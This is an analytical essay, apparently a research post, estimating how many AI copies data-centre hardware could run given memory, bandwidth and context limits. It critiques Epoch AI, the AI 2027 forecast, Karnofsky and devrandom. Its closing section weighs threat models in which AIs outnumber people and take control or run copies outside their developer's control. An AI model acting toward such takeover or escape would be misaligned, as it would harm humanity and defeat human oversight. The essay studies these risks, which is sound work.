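The October estimate doesn't model memory bandwidth. Epoch AI acknowledges this in a note and says that long contexts would appear in its calculation as lower utilization of the chips' arithmetic capacity. Its utilization range of 5 to 30% therefore has to account for all of memory's effects on output.

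Generating 19 trillion tokens a day, or 220 million per second, limits how much context each token can use. As a rough estimate, if each H100-equivalent has an H100's 3.3 TB/s of bandwidth and reaches 30% of it, the chips can read about 2.2 GB per token. Even if reading the weights took no bandwidth, that would be enough for about 60,000 tokens of context with a compressed cache like Kimi K2.6's, but only about 6,600 with a cache like Llama 3 70B's.

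The estimate of 7 million digital workers is plausible for ChatGPT, where most conversations are short, but it may be too high for agents. It combines the token output of a service that mostly handles chats with the tokens per working day of longer software tasks. OpenAI's chips would generate fewer tokens if they ran agents with long contexts instead of chats. In Epoch AI's later figures for Kimi K2.6, output falls by 70% when inputs grow from 8,000 to 25,000 tokens. The same drop would reduce the 7 million workers to about 2 million. With inputs of 128,000 tokens and no saved caches, the number would fall to about 175,000, though saved caches would avoid much of that loss.

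The estimate's chip count is also out of date. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and split its computing capacity that year about evenly between inference and research. That leaves about 870,000 for inference, 1.8 times as many as in the October estimate. Using this figure would raise the median to about 13 million workers. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI together used another 4.4 million H100-equivalents. If all five companies devoted half of their chips to inference, the same method would give about 45 million workers.

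These numbers apply only to tasks the AI can do. Many jobs include other tasks, so the numbers don't measure how many employees AI could replace. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on work that its own staff do, and none met its standard for an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

The blog post *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* estimates 6.8 million, almost the same number as Epoch AI, but for the whole world and by a different definition. It counts each copy that writes 100 tokens per second as one digital employee. It assumes that 3.6 million GPUs similar to the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, are available for inference, and that a server with eight of them runs 15 copies after setting aside half its capacity for busy periods. If each copy wrote 35 tokens per second instead,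 the same total output would come from 19 million copies. The post assumes that input uses no capacity because agents reuse their caches, which is the opposite extreme from Epoch AI's assumption that all input is new. By the post's estimate, one copy could do the work of 10 to 100 people on code and documents, so a digital employee is not equivalent to one human worker.

### The forecast behind AI 2027

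*AI 2027* is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. Its supplement *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates how many copies of its AI systems the leading AI company could run to do this research. The estimate is based on memory bandwidth, unlike Epoch AI's estimate of digital workers.

The forecast assumes the company designs its own inference chip. Each chip has as much silicon as 60 H100s, 100 times the arithmetic speed of one H100, 17.8 TB of HBM stacked on top of the processor and 720 TB/s of memory bandwidth. In the first quarter of 2027, the company uses 6% of its computing capacity, about 4,000 of these chips, to run AI researchers.

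Dean calculates how many copies of a model with 10 trillion 4-bit weights can run on one chip. The weights take up 5 TB and another 1.8 TB is reserved for other purposes, which leaves 11 TB for caches. With 20,000 tokens of context per copy, the forecast is that 440 copies fit. In each pass, the chip reads the weights and all the caches, 16 TB in total, so each copy writes 45 tokens per second.

With 440 copies in 11 TB, each cache takes up 25 GB. The dimensions Dean gives for the model (250 layers, with keys and values of 50,000 half-byte numbers each) would require 250 GB for 20,000 tokens. Dean accounts for the difference in a footnote, applying a factor of 0.1 for grouped-query attention. This is reasonable, since groups of eight query heads already share keys and values in Llama 3 70B.

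Even so, the forecast allows for much larger caches than current models have, at 1.25 MB per token, about 36 times as much as Kimi K2.6 needs. But it also assumes 20,000 tokens of context, which is short for an agent that does research, so the two assumptions roughly offset each other. A 25 GB cache could hold 128,000 tokens at 195 kB per token, which is still over five times as much as Kimi K2.6 needs.

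The stated memory capacity of 17.8 TB doesn't match another footnote, which gives the chip 360 stacks of HBM with 2 TB/s and 24 GB each. Those stacks would provide the stated bandwidth of 720 TB/s but only 8.6 TB of memory, about half the stated capacity. Reaching 17.8 TB would take stacks of about 49 GB. HBM4 stacks can be that large, so the mistake may be in the footnote. But if the chip had only 8.6 TB, just 1.8 TB would be left for caches, and the number of copies per chip would drop from 440 to 74.

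The forecast's main result avoids this problem because it assumes fewer, faster copies. For the first quarter of 2027, Dean expects 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second, or 75 copies per chip. If four chips share one set of weights and run 300 copies, they read 5 TB of weights and 7.5 TB of caches in each pass. At a combined 2,880 TB/s, they can do this about 230 times per second, which matches the forecast speed. The 12.5 TB fits easily in four chips, even with the smaller memory.

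This calculation uses the full listed bandwidth. At 30% of it, the four chips would make 69 passes per second. Speculative decoding, which the forecast doesn't include, would bring the speed back up to about 207 tokens per second.

### Whether arithmetic would run out first

The forecast gives enough figures to check whether its chips would run out of arithmetic capacity before memory bandwidth. A dense model with 10 trillion weights performs 20 trillion operations per token, and the chip can perform about 99,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If it does 4-bit arithmetic four times as fast, writing alone would use the following shares of its arithmetic capacity.

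| Quarter of 2027 | Chips | Copies | Tokens per second for each copy | Weights in the model | Share of arithmetic capacity needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4,000 | 300,000 | 230 | 10 trillion | 87% |
| Second | 6,000 | 400,000 | 290 | 10 trillion | 98% |
| Third | 8,000 | 500,000 | 360 | 5 trillion | 57% |
| Fourth | 10,000 | 600,000 | 430 | 2 trillion | 26% |

In the first half of the year, the chips would need nearly all of their listed arithmetic speed just to write text. Real systems in Epoch AI's benchmark data reached about 65% of the listed speed, so arithmetic would already limit the chips more than memory bandwidth would at its full listed rate.

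If the AI researchers read 12.5 new tokens for each one they wrote, as today's coding agents do, they would need 13.5 times as much arithmetic as the table shows. The chips could then run only about 25,000 copies in the first quarter instead of 300,000.

More copies could run if the model were sparser. Dean measures size in "dense-equivalent" weights, and says that a mixture-of-experts model with 20 trillion weights that uses 2.5 trillion per token would count as 10 trillion. Such a model needs a quarter of the arithmetic of a dense model with 10 trillion weights, so about 100,000 copies could run, but its weights would take up 10 TB instead of 5 TB. A chip with faster 4-bit arithmetic could also run more copies. Rubin's 4-bit arithmetic is almost nine times as fast as its 16-bit arithmetic, which would roughly double these numbers.

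Compute would therefore probably be the first limit in early 2027 if the copies read as much new text as coding agents do now. In the forecast, a model with a fifth as many weights, and so a fifth of the arithmetic per token, is more capable than the earlier one by the end of the year. With a sparse model of that size, 600,000 copies could both read and write at the forecast speed, so the forecast for late 2027 depends less on hardware than on very fast progress in algorithms.

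The forecast's figures for the world's computing capacity have held up well so far. Dean expected 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the number sold by then at about 20 million, of which about 16 million were probably in operation. The custom chip is still hypothetical, but the forecast doesn't depend on it, because about 2,100 Rubin racks would have the same bandwidth as the 4,000 chips and more than three times their 4-bit arithmetic speed. Measured by 16-bit speed, those racks would equal about 590,000 H100s, more than the 400,000 that Dean allots to this work.

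The supplement gives inconsistent final numbers. Its summary lists about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, while the detailed forecast has 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second.

### The estimates in the same units

The next table converts the estimates to copies running at 35 tokens per second each. It also converts them to worker-equivalents, using Epoch AI's lowest and highest figures for a working day, 240,000 and 8 million tokens, and assuming the hardware runs around the clock.

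| Estimate | Output (tokens per second) | Copies at 35 tokens per second | Worker-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Blackwell racks, 25,000 tokens of input (Epoch AI) | 6 billion | 170 million | 65 million to 2.2 billion |
| All Blackwell racks, 128,000 tokens of input (Epoch AI) | 500 million | 14 million | 5 to 180 million |
| World's GPUs for inference, early 2026 (blog post) | 680 million | 19 million | 7 to 240 million |
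| OpenAI, late 2025 (Epoch AI) | 220 million | 6 million | 2 to 80 million |
| Leading company's AI researchers, early 2027 (Dean) | 69 million | 2 million | 0.7 to 25 million |

The *AI 2027* forecast has the smallest total output because it covers only 6% of one company's hardware and assumes a very large model. Its 300,000 copies produce as much as 2 million copies would at the slower speed. The last column is least meaningful for this row because the tokens-per-day figures come from GPT-5, while the forecast is about a much more capable model.

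The highest number of worker-equivalents in each row is 33 times the lowest. Context length makes a twelvefold difference between the first two rows. For existing hardware, the work done per token is therefore more uncertain than the number of tokens.

No single company has enough chips to run the worldwide totals. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's operating AI chips at the end of 2025, and that the five largest developers together used less than half. For agents that have 128,000 tokens of context and reuse their caches, the estimate of 50 million copies on Blackwell scales up to about 120 million on all AI chips. If OpenAI had an eighth of those chips and used half of them for inference, it could have run 7 or 8 million copies.

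### How fast the number can grow

Epoch AI has changed how it measures the world's capacity to run models since May 2026, when it published its estimate of 3.4-fold growth a year. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, also by Li, combines this index with chip sales and finds that capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing speed grew 2.6-fold, so a measure based only on arithmetic would have understated the growth.

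The 4.6-fold figure doesn't measure growth in installed bandwidth, which was probably slower in 2026 because of the HBM shortage. Newer systems also run agents better for other reasons, such as faster links between chips.

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI's newest estimate of the agent population, uses expected HBM shipments from 2025 to 2027 to calculate how many GB300-equivalent GPUs could be built. It concludes that this hardware could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable current models, or billions on cheaper ones. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives the upper bound as nearly 2 billion. Slow data centre construction could delay bringing all the chips into use.

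The large difference between capable and cheap models matters because today's cheap models can do what expensive ones did a year or two ago. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give an example from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science questions. In January 2025, scoring 75% with OpenAI's o3-mini cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents per question.

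Multiplying this trend by the growth in hardware would count some improvements twice, because cheaper hardware is one reason for the falling cost. AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective per year, according to Epoch AI, so better models, better software and lower profit margins would account for the remaining improvement of about tenfold a year. If all of that and the growth in hardware went into running more copies at a fixed level of ability, the number of copies could grow about 34-fold in a year, from 14 million at the end of 2025 to nearly 500 million at the end of 2026.

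That is probably too high for agents. A multiple-choice question needs little context, so the KV cache adds much less to its cost than to that of a long coding session. Other measurements are also lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year at fixed benchmark performance, and cites another study that found an annual fall of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test but only 3.2-fold on another.

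*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower trend, with quality-adjusted prices falling by about half per year, based on 21,000 posted prices for over 3,000 models. Much of the difference may be because Roodman tracked the cheapest way to reach a score, while Zhu's index covers the whole market, including models that offer poor value. The result also depends on the choice of benchmarks. When benchmarks that may have leaked into training data are excluded, the index changes by 0.49 log points a year, compared with a decline of 0.73 when all are included.

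More importantly for the number of workers, Zhu also finds that the price per completed task has stopped falling, because reasoning models use more tokens, which has cancelled out the lower price per token. Buyers have used the gains to get better answers instead of more answers of the same quality. If that continues, the number of worker-equivalents will grow only about as fast as spending on AI, even while the number of tokens grows much faster. Epoch AI reports that the largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year.

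Longer contexts reduce the number of copies that can run at once. In Epoch AI's worldwide totals, going from 25,000 to 128,000 input tokens cuts output twelvefold, which cancels two years of hardware growth at 3.4-fold a year. If agents reuse saved caches, the loss is closer to fivefold, or about 16 months of growth. The table compares these effects.

| Change | Effect on the number of copies |
|---|---|
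| One year of hardware growth, same model and context (Epoch AI, May 2026) | 3.4 times as many |
| One year of growth in capacity for agents (Li) | 4.6 times as many |
| One year of falling cost at the same benchmark score and spending (Roodman) | up to 13 times as many |
| Contexts of 128,000 tokens instead of 25,000, all input new | one twelfth |
| Contexts of 128,000 tokens instead of 25,000, histories cached | about one fifth |

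Use per person is growing as well. Epoch AI estimates from Meta's reported token use that each employee there uses about a million output tokens a day, which one copy running at 35 tokens per second generates in eight hours. Some engineers at Apple can reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens, enough to keep about eight copies of Kimi K2.6 generating around the clock. If every software developer who uses AI daily matched the Meta rate, developers alone would need 6 million copies; at the Apple rate, they would need 114 million. The higher figure is more than twice the 50 million copies that all Blackwell racks from 2025 could run with long, cached histories.

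Compressed caches need less memory, which can make up for very long contexts. Two billion contexts of 128,000 tokens would take up 9 million TB on Kimi K2.6, more than four times all the HBM in the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. On DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash they would take up about 230,000 TB, and the Blackwell racks sold by then could hold three times that much. However, the racks couldn't generate text for all of these contexts at once at a useful speed, because each rack would have to run more than 40,000 of them.

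## The argument that training hardware can run millions of copies

The estimates so far start from the chips that companies use to run models. An older argument starts from the computation needed to train a model, so people can apply it to models that don't exist yet. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it.
2. When training ends, the same machines can run copies.
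3. Arithmetic limits how many copies they can run, so dividing the training computation by what one copy needs gives the number of copies.
4. Each copy does the job of at least one human worker.
5. Whoever trains the first model that can do human work therefore has a huge workforce on the day training ends.

### Three versions

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on the blog Cold Takes. Karnofsky assumed that around 2036 a company trains an AI that can do anything a person working remotely can do. In this scenario, training takes 10³⁰ operations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second, so the computation used for training could run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. If training took a year, the same machines could run 300 million copies for the following year,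 which Karnofsky puts at 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

Both inputs are based on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computation such an AI would need, partly by comparison with the brain. Karnofsky chose values that fit an early arrival. The computation needed to run the AI is a tenth of the report's central estimate, and the computation used to train it is about ten times the report's central estimate of what would be available in 2036.

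*We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a forum post by devrandom (2024), bases its estimate on existing hardware. A compute overhang exists if there is already enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems when someone develops the software for them. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on a cluster of about 24,000 H100s. If each H100 generates 2,000 tokens per second across all the copies it runs, and each copy needs 40 tokens per second, the cluster can run 24,000 × 2,000 / 40 = 1.2 million copies. The post assumes that similar ratios will hold for artificial general intelligence (AGI).

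In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expects that a company will be able to use the resources that trained a "powerful AI" to run millions of instances of it at 10 to 100 times human speed. He says this matches projected cluster sizes for about 2027, but gives no calculation. Later in the essay, he asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses.

Karnofsky calculates total running time, while devrandom calculates how many copies can run at once. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, and training takes roughly three times as much arithmetic per token as writing does. The computation used to train the 70B model could therefore have produced 45 trillion tokens, which would keep 1.2 million copies busy for only 11 days. The copies could keep running after that, because Meta still has the cluster. But the number that can run at once depends on how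 fast the company trained the model as well as on how much computation it used. If Karnofsky's training run took three months on four times as many machines, the same division would give 1.2 billion copies.

### How much cheaper a copy is than the training run

Model size mostly cancels out of this comparison. As a commenter on devrandom's post pointed out, a model with ten times as many weights takes ten times as much compute to train on the same data and ten times as much to run. The number of copies therefore depends mainly on the amount of training data, which usually grows with the model.

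At about 8 tokens per second, the human thinking speed that Epoch AI uses, Karnofsky's 10¹⁶ seconds of running time would produce 83 quadrillion tokens. The model would then have to train on about 28 quadrillion tokens, nearly 2,000 times as many as Llama 3.

A common rule of thumb for getting the best model from a fixed training budget is to use about 20 training tokens per weight. With 10³⁰ operations, the rule gives a dense model with about 90 trillion weights. One copy at thinking speed would need 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, 15 times Karnofsky's figure, so the machines could run about 21 million copies instead of 300 million. But another commenter mentions analyses that recommend training a smaller model for longer than the rule suggests, because the computation saved on later requests can outweigh the extra computation used in training. A smaller model would bring the number of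 copies closer to Karnofsky's.

devrandom later became less confident because of OpenAI's o-series, models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. If the first AGI needs a lot of computation to run, devrandom wrote, there would be "much less overhang". Long reasoning doesn't make each token much more expensive, but it means a copy needs more tokens for the same task. The cluster could still run many copies, and each would get less done.

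The premise that training takes far more compute than running one copy therefore looks sound, though the ratio is uncertain. A comment on the AI Impacts blog explains that this matters because a single training run could take the world from nobody having some capability to anyone with the weights being able to run many copies.

### Switching the machines to running copies

Companies train and run models on the same kinds of GPUs. They already run many copies of a model during training, because reinforcement learning has the model write long attempts at a task and then adjusts its weights according to the results. A training cluster therefore needs little new hardware to serve the finished model.

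Some of the cluster may be unavailable for running copies, however, because the company will probably want to start training the next model. OpenAI used about half its computing capacity for research in 2025. Running copies on only half of the cluster would halve the estimates above, which matters little when other inputs differ by factors of ten or more.

The larger difficulty is that the machines perform fewer operations per second when running copies than when training. Benjamin Todd's *How much AI inference can we do* works through an example with GPT-4 on the A100, an NVIDIA chip from 2020. Dividing the chip's listed speed by the operations per token gives about 560 tokens per second. If the chip had to read all the active weights separately for each token, it could produce only 4 tokens per second. From a cost estimate by SemiAnalysis, Todd infers that it produced about 60, which is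 about a tenth of what its listed speed would allow. Training reaches about a third of the listed speed. At these rates, Karnofsky's figure of 300 million copies would fall to about 90 million.

A commenter on Todd's post reported a wider gap. On eight H100s, Llama 3 70B processed 100,000 input tokens per second but generated only 3,200 output tokens per second with long prompts. That is 400 per chip, a fifth of the rate devrandom assumed. At that rate, Meta's cluster would run 240,000 copies instead of 1.2 million. The commenter used standard software and said the setup was probably far from optimal.

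### Caches against token prices

Jacob Cannell, whose start-up vast.ai runs a market for computing power, objected to devrandom's calculation in the comments. Cannell argued that memory was already a tighter limit than arithmetic, because each copy needs its own KV cache. If AGI needs 100 trillion weights and each cache is only 1% as large as the weights, a million copies would need about 10 million GPUs. This estimate is roughly right for H100s. At one byte per weight, each cache takes up 1 TB, so a million caches would fill 12.5 million 80 GB chips.

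devrandom asked whether training wouldn't need the additional GPUs too. In that case the training cluster would be larger, and it could still run about a million copies. Cannell replied that training, like prefill, can keep the chips busy with few texts in memory, while copies that are writing need a large batch. Cannell put that batch at up to 1,000 copies for an H100. With 1 TB of cache each, those copies would need 1,000 TB of memory.

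A third commenter replied that OpenAI charged three times as much for output as for input at the time, and Anthropic five times as much. If prices roughly follow costs, writing output is only 3 to 10 times less efficient than reading input, and the commenter doubted that larger models would change that ratio much.

Cannell replied that these prices are averages over many requests, most of which need little context. A price based on costs would be more like rent for the memory a request takes up at each step. Suppose every request filled its context and each cache took up 10% of the machine's memory. At most ten copies could then share each read of the weights. The chip needs 1,000 copies to use its full arithmetic capacity, so ten would use 1% of it. If processing input used 30%, output should cost 30 times as much as input.

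The price argument is fairly convincing for the average request. The commenter on Todd's post estimated that reading input uses 50 to 75% of a chip's arithmetic capacity. If output costs five times as much as input, writing uses 10 to 15%, close to Todd's figure of 10%. Even on these figures, dividing by arithmetic capacity overstates the number of copies about threefold. The price ratio has also been stable. Willison (2026), in *99 posts tagged "llm-pricing"*, lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 for input and $40 for output, the same as Claude Fable 5.2.

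Prices are weaker evidence about agents that all have long contexts. *Token economics* (jianyuh, 2026) attributes higher prices for long contexts to the time needed to read memory, but that explanation fits poorly with OpenAI's surcharge, which is larger on input than on output. According to Epoch AI's *Long context latency scaling GPT vs Claude*, the surcharge starts at 272,000 tokens, where the ratio of output to input prices falls from 5 to 3.75. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's prices come close to the 30-fold ratio in Cannell's example, but neither company has to price each request at its own cost.

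### Meta's cluster in bytes

Memory capacity gives an estimate that doesn't require interpreting prices. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory. Llama 3 70B takes up 140 GB at 16 bits, which leaves 500 GB for caches. If 3,000 of these servers run 1.2 million copies, each server runs 400 copies and each copy gets 1.25 GB of cache. At 0.33 MB per token, that is enough for about 3,800 tokens, or seven minutes of human thought at the 9 tokens per second that Cannell assumes.

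The throughput in devrandom's calculation is realistic for contexts of about 1,500 tokens. Finn's *How fast can an LLM go?* models a system with the bandwidth of two H100s running 64 sequences, averaging 1,536 tokens each, through a 70B model with 8-bit weights and caches. One pass takes 12.75 milliseconds, which gives about 2,500 tokens per second per chip. This is a theoretical maximum, but it is close to devrandom's 2,000.

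With 128,000 tokens of context, each copy needs the 42 GB that Singh calculated, so a server can hold 11 or 12 copies and the whole cluster about 36,000. The original estimate is more than 30 times too high for agents with contexts that long.

Cannell was therefore right that caches are important, but wrong that devrandom had simply divided by arithmetic speed. The calculation used 2,000 tokens per second, which takes about 28% of an H100's listed 16-bit speed, so it already allowed for some inefficiency. Using the full speed would have given 4.2 million copies. The mistake was using a speed for short contexts without stating the context length.

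Cannell's example of a cache that takes up 10% of the memory was also reasonable for the hardware and models of 2024, since a 42 GB cache takes up 7% of an eight-GPU server's memory. A 128,000-token cache for Kimi K2.6 takes up 0.03% of a GB200 rack's memory. The share has fallen about 200-fold because the rack has more memory than the server and Kimi K2.6 compresses its cache.

Memory can still be the limit in practice. Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* describes tests of Kimi K2.6 on H200s in which the system had room for only 32 requests at once with a 16-bit cache. Switching to an 8-bit cache let it serve 64 and generate 41% more tokens in total. Arithmetic speed couldn't have been the limit with the 16-bit cache, because output rose when more requests fitted.

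### Karnofsky's figure in bytes

Karnofsky's model is hypothetical, but the same test works with present hardware. Performing 10³⁰ operations in a year requires 3.2 × 10²² per second. A GB200 rack can perform 3.6 × 10¹⁷ 8-bit operations per second, half its 4-bit speed. If training uses 40% of that, the company needs about 220,000 racks, more than four times the number of GB200 and GB300 racks sold by the end of 2025. Those 220,000 racks would have about 3 exabytes (EB) of HBM, or 3 million TB.

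At 35 tokens per second, 10¹⁴ operations per second is enough to run a model that uses 1.4 trillion weights per token. If the model is dense and stored at 4 bits per weight, one set of weights takes up 0.7 TB. Keeping a set in every rack leaves about 2.8 EB for caches, or 9.3 GB for each of 300 million copies.

The table shows what this means for different cache sizes. The first three come from existing models, and the last is the one Dean assumed for *AI 2027*.

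| Cache per token | Example | Memory for 300 million copies with 128,000 tokens | Copies that fit with 128,000 tokens | Longest context for 300 million copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 890 bytes | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.03 EB | 25 billion | 10 million tokens |
| 35 kB | Kimi K2.6 | 1.35 EB | 620 million | 270,000 tokens |
| 328 kB | Llama 3 70B | 12.6 EB | 67 million | 28,000 tokens |
| 1.25 MB | *AI 2027* forecast | 48 EB | 18 million | 7,500 tokens |

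Whether Karnofsky's 300 million copies fit in memory depends on how well the future model compresses its context, a factor the original calculation leaves out. The copies would need less than half the racks' memory with a cache like Kimi K2.6's, but 16 times the racks' memory with the cache from the *AI 2027* forecast. They fit if the cache takes up no more than about 73 kB per token, which is roughly twice what Kimi K2.6 uses and less than a quarter of what Llama 3 70B uses.

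The size of the training run hardly affects this result. If a copy needs *c* operations per second, and a rack has *M* bytes of memory and uses a share *u* of its listed speed *F*, then before subtracting the weights,

memory per copy = *c* × *M* / (*u* × *F*)

For Karnofsky's copies, this gives 10¹⁴ × 13.4 TB / (0.4 × 3.6 × 10¹⁷) = 9.3 GB of memory per copy. A larger or faster training run needs more racks, which add memory and copies in the same proportion.

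Models that do more arithmetic get more memory per copy, because fewer copies share the machines. The dense model with 90 trillion weights would leave about 140 GB for each of its 21 million copies, so even the large cache from *AI 2027* would almost fit. Llama 3 70B needs only 5.6 × 10¹² operations per second at devrandom's speed, so each copy gets 1.6 GB, including its share of the weights. The argument is therefore most likely to fail for models that do little arithmetic per token but have large caches.

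Several other things could change the result:

- **Paused copies.** With 1.9 paused copies for every active one, as in the coding sessions with a five-minute limit, the caches on Kimi K2.6 would need 3.9 EB, more than the racks have. Moving paused caches to slower memory would solve this.
- **Bandwidth.** At 35 tokens per second and 30% of listed bandwidth, the racks could read caches of Kimi's size for about 207 million copies. Speculative decoding would raise that above 300 million. At human thinking speed, bandwidth wouldn't be the limit even without it.
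- **Newer chips.** For the same amount of 4-bit arithmetic, a Rubin rack has less than half as much memory as a GB200 rack. If the same were true at 8 bits, the boundary would fall to about 32 kB per token, slightly below what Kimi K2.6 needs. At 16 bits, the two racks have about the same amount of memory per operation.

By 2036 both chips and caches will be different. Recent models such as V4.1-Flash suggest that caches can shrink much faster than memory per operation does. If a model that can do human work can use such a small cache, this much hardware will have enough memory capacity for 300 million copies. It isn't yet clear whether such a model can, because DeepSeek's long-context tests don't cover months of work on one project.

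### Millions of copies at ten times human speed

Amodei's version of the argument also requires the copies to run fast, which makes bandwidth more important. Ten times human thinking speed is about 83 tokens per second. A GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6 with 128,000 tokens of context and 30% of listed bandwidth can read the caches of about 350 copies fast enough to sustain that speed, or 1,270 with speculative decoding.

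A million copies would therefore need between 800 and 2,900 racks, ignoring the computation needed to process new input. The higher number equals about 480,000 H100s, roughly a quarter of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. A large company could thus plausibly run millions of copies at this speed in 2027 if the powerful AI costs no more to run than Kimi K2.6, though it may well cost more.

The upper end of the range, 100 times human speed, is about 830 tokens per second. At Epoch AI's fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per pass, a GPU rack couldn't reach that speed even with three tokens per pass. Reaching it would require faster communication between chips or SRAM machines like the Groq 3 LPX, which have far less memory for long contexts.

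Amodei's country of 50 million geniuses is also a much larger claim than the millions of instances in the definition. He supposes that the country can take ten cognitive actions for every one that people take. At that speed, 50 million copies would need 39,000 to 143,000 GB200 racks under the same assumptions. The world had 48,000 GB200 and GB300 racks at the end of 2025. Amodei offers the number as an analogy, but readers could easily take it as a forecast for one cluster.

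### Whether a copy does a worker's job

All three versions assume a model that can do human work, so the failures of today's models don't refute them. But the assumption affects how many copies can run. A worker who knows a project can draw on a lot of information about it, which current models mostly have to keep in their context. The more context a job requires, the fewer copies fit on the machines. Each of the 1.2 million copies on Meta's cluster would have had room for a few pages of context.

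Cannell made a similar point about cost. GPT-4 Turbo had a context window of 128,000 tokens, equivalent to about four hours of human thought. Filling it cost $1.25, and writing 1,000 useful tokens cost another $0.03. Since 1,000 tokens are equivalent to about two minutes of thought, the model cost around $41 per hour of thought, as much as a human worker.

Saved caches have lowered this cost. Willison puts the price of GPT-6.2 Astra at $0.40 per million cached tokens. Reading the same history from the cache now costs about 5 cents and writing 1,000 tokens costs 4 cents, which comes to about $3 per hour. The price of context is much less of an obstacle than it was in 2024, at least while the provider still has the cache.

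Copies could also learn a job through fine-tuning, further training that changes the weights. devrandom argued that copies would cooperate better than people because the results of one fine-tuning run can be shared with all of them. One commenter objected that training a model on one task tends to make it worse at others, so a company couldn't merge a million separately trained versions into one. Another replied that training already combines updates from thousands of processors, and that copies could send difficult examples to a central system and download small updates.

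Specialised versions would need more memory only if there were very many of them. Karnofsky's 220,000 racks each hold a set of weights already, so every rack could run a different specialist without using more memory. But if every copy had its own full set of weights, only 19 copies would fit on a rack, or about 4 million in total, and they would lose the benefit of batching. Storing only small changes to a common set of weights would avoid most of these problems.

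Even if each copy matches a person, a million copies may not achieve what a million people would. Cole Wyeth, another commenter, pointed out that people benefit from being different from one another, while identical copies may share blind spots. A user called snewman asked why a few million AGIs would outcompete 8 billion people. devrandom answered that the AGIs would be more capable than the average person and better organised, and could concentrate on AI research while most people keep civilisation running. snewman replied that if AI research were the most valuable use of people's time, many more of them would already be doing it. Hardware figures can't settle this disagreement because they only help estimate how many copies could run, not what the copies would achieve.

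### The day training ends

Epoch AI cites an estimate that providers already process about 5 billion tokens per second worldwide, counting both input and output. Many of the world's chips in 2026 are therefore running older models for paying customers, rather than sitting idle or being used only for training. This means the world would not go suddenly from no AI workers to millions, as the conclusion suggests.

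devrandom mentions a related possibility, that a group of weaker models could together reach the level of AGI before any single model does. Each AGI would then take more hardware to run, so there would be fewer of them at first. Something like this seems more likely now than in 2024, since companies already run large teams of agents.

Karnofsky treats the 300 million copies only as a starting point, because they could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the same machines. The Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt* includes a debate about a stronger claim, that tens of billions of superintelligences would exist within about a year of the first human-level AI. Better algorithms could reduce the arithmetic and shrink the cache within that time. Expanding HBM production would take longer, because a factory that isn't already under construction needs more than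 three years.

On the first day, the company has only the machines it already owns or rents. If it replaces an older model with a new one of similar size and cache, it can run about the same number of copies, and each copy can do more.

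## What memory limits change in threat models

Realistic assumptions about memory and context can make an estimated AI population ten to a hundred times smaller. Meta's cluster could run about 36,000 copies with 128,000 tokens of context each, while the original estimate was 1.2 million. The *AI 2027* forecast of 300,000 AI researchers falls to about 25,000 if they read as much new text as today's coding agents do. How much a correction of this size matters depends on the threat.

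| Threat model | Copies involved | What a much smaller population changes |
|---|---|---|
| AIs outnumber people and take control | tens to hundreds of millions | most of the argument |
| AIs automate research inside one company | tens of thousands to millions | the pace, by an uncertain amount |
| Copies run outside their developer's control | one to many thousands | how much they can do, but not whether they can exist |
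| A few very fast or very capable copies act alone | one to about a thousand | almost nothing |

If memory limits make the population of agents smaller, it may still reach the same size later. If the world's capacity to run models grows 3.4-fold a year, a population ten times smaller would catch up in just under two years, and one a hundred times smaller in just under four. At 34-fold a year, the fastest growth considered earlier, the delays would be about 8 and 16 months.

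### AIs that outnumber people

Memory limits mainly weaken the second of two ways AIs could defeat humanity that Karnofsky describes in the Cold Takes post with the estimate of 300 million copies. In the first, an AI becomes far more intelligent than people and wins through better plans, manipulation or new weapons. In the second, AIs are only about as capable as people but win through numbers and resources.

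Karnofsky writes that the 300 million copies would be over a thousand times as many as the employees of Intel or Google, over a hundred times as many as the active and reserve members of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. A tenth as many copies would be at most 1% of the working-age population, and a hundredth as many would be about equal in number to the US armed forces. A coordinated group of that size could still do enormous harm, but it couldn't rely on numbers to defeat everyone else. It would need human allies, control of weapons, or abilities that people lack, which brings the argument closer to Karnofsky's first version.

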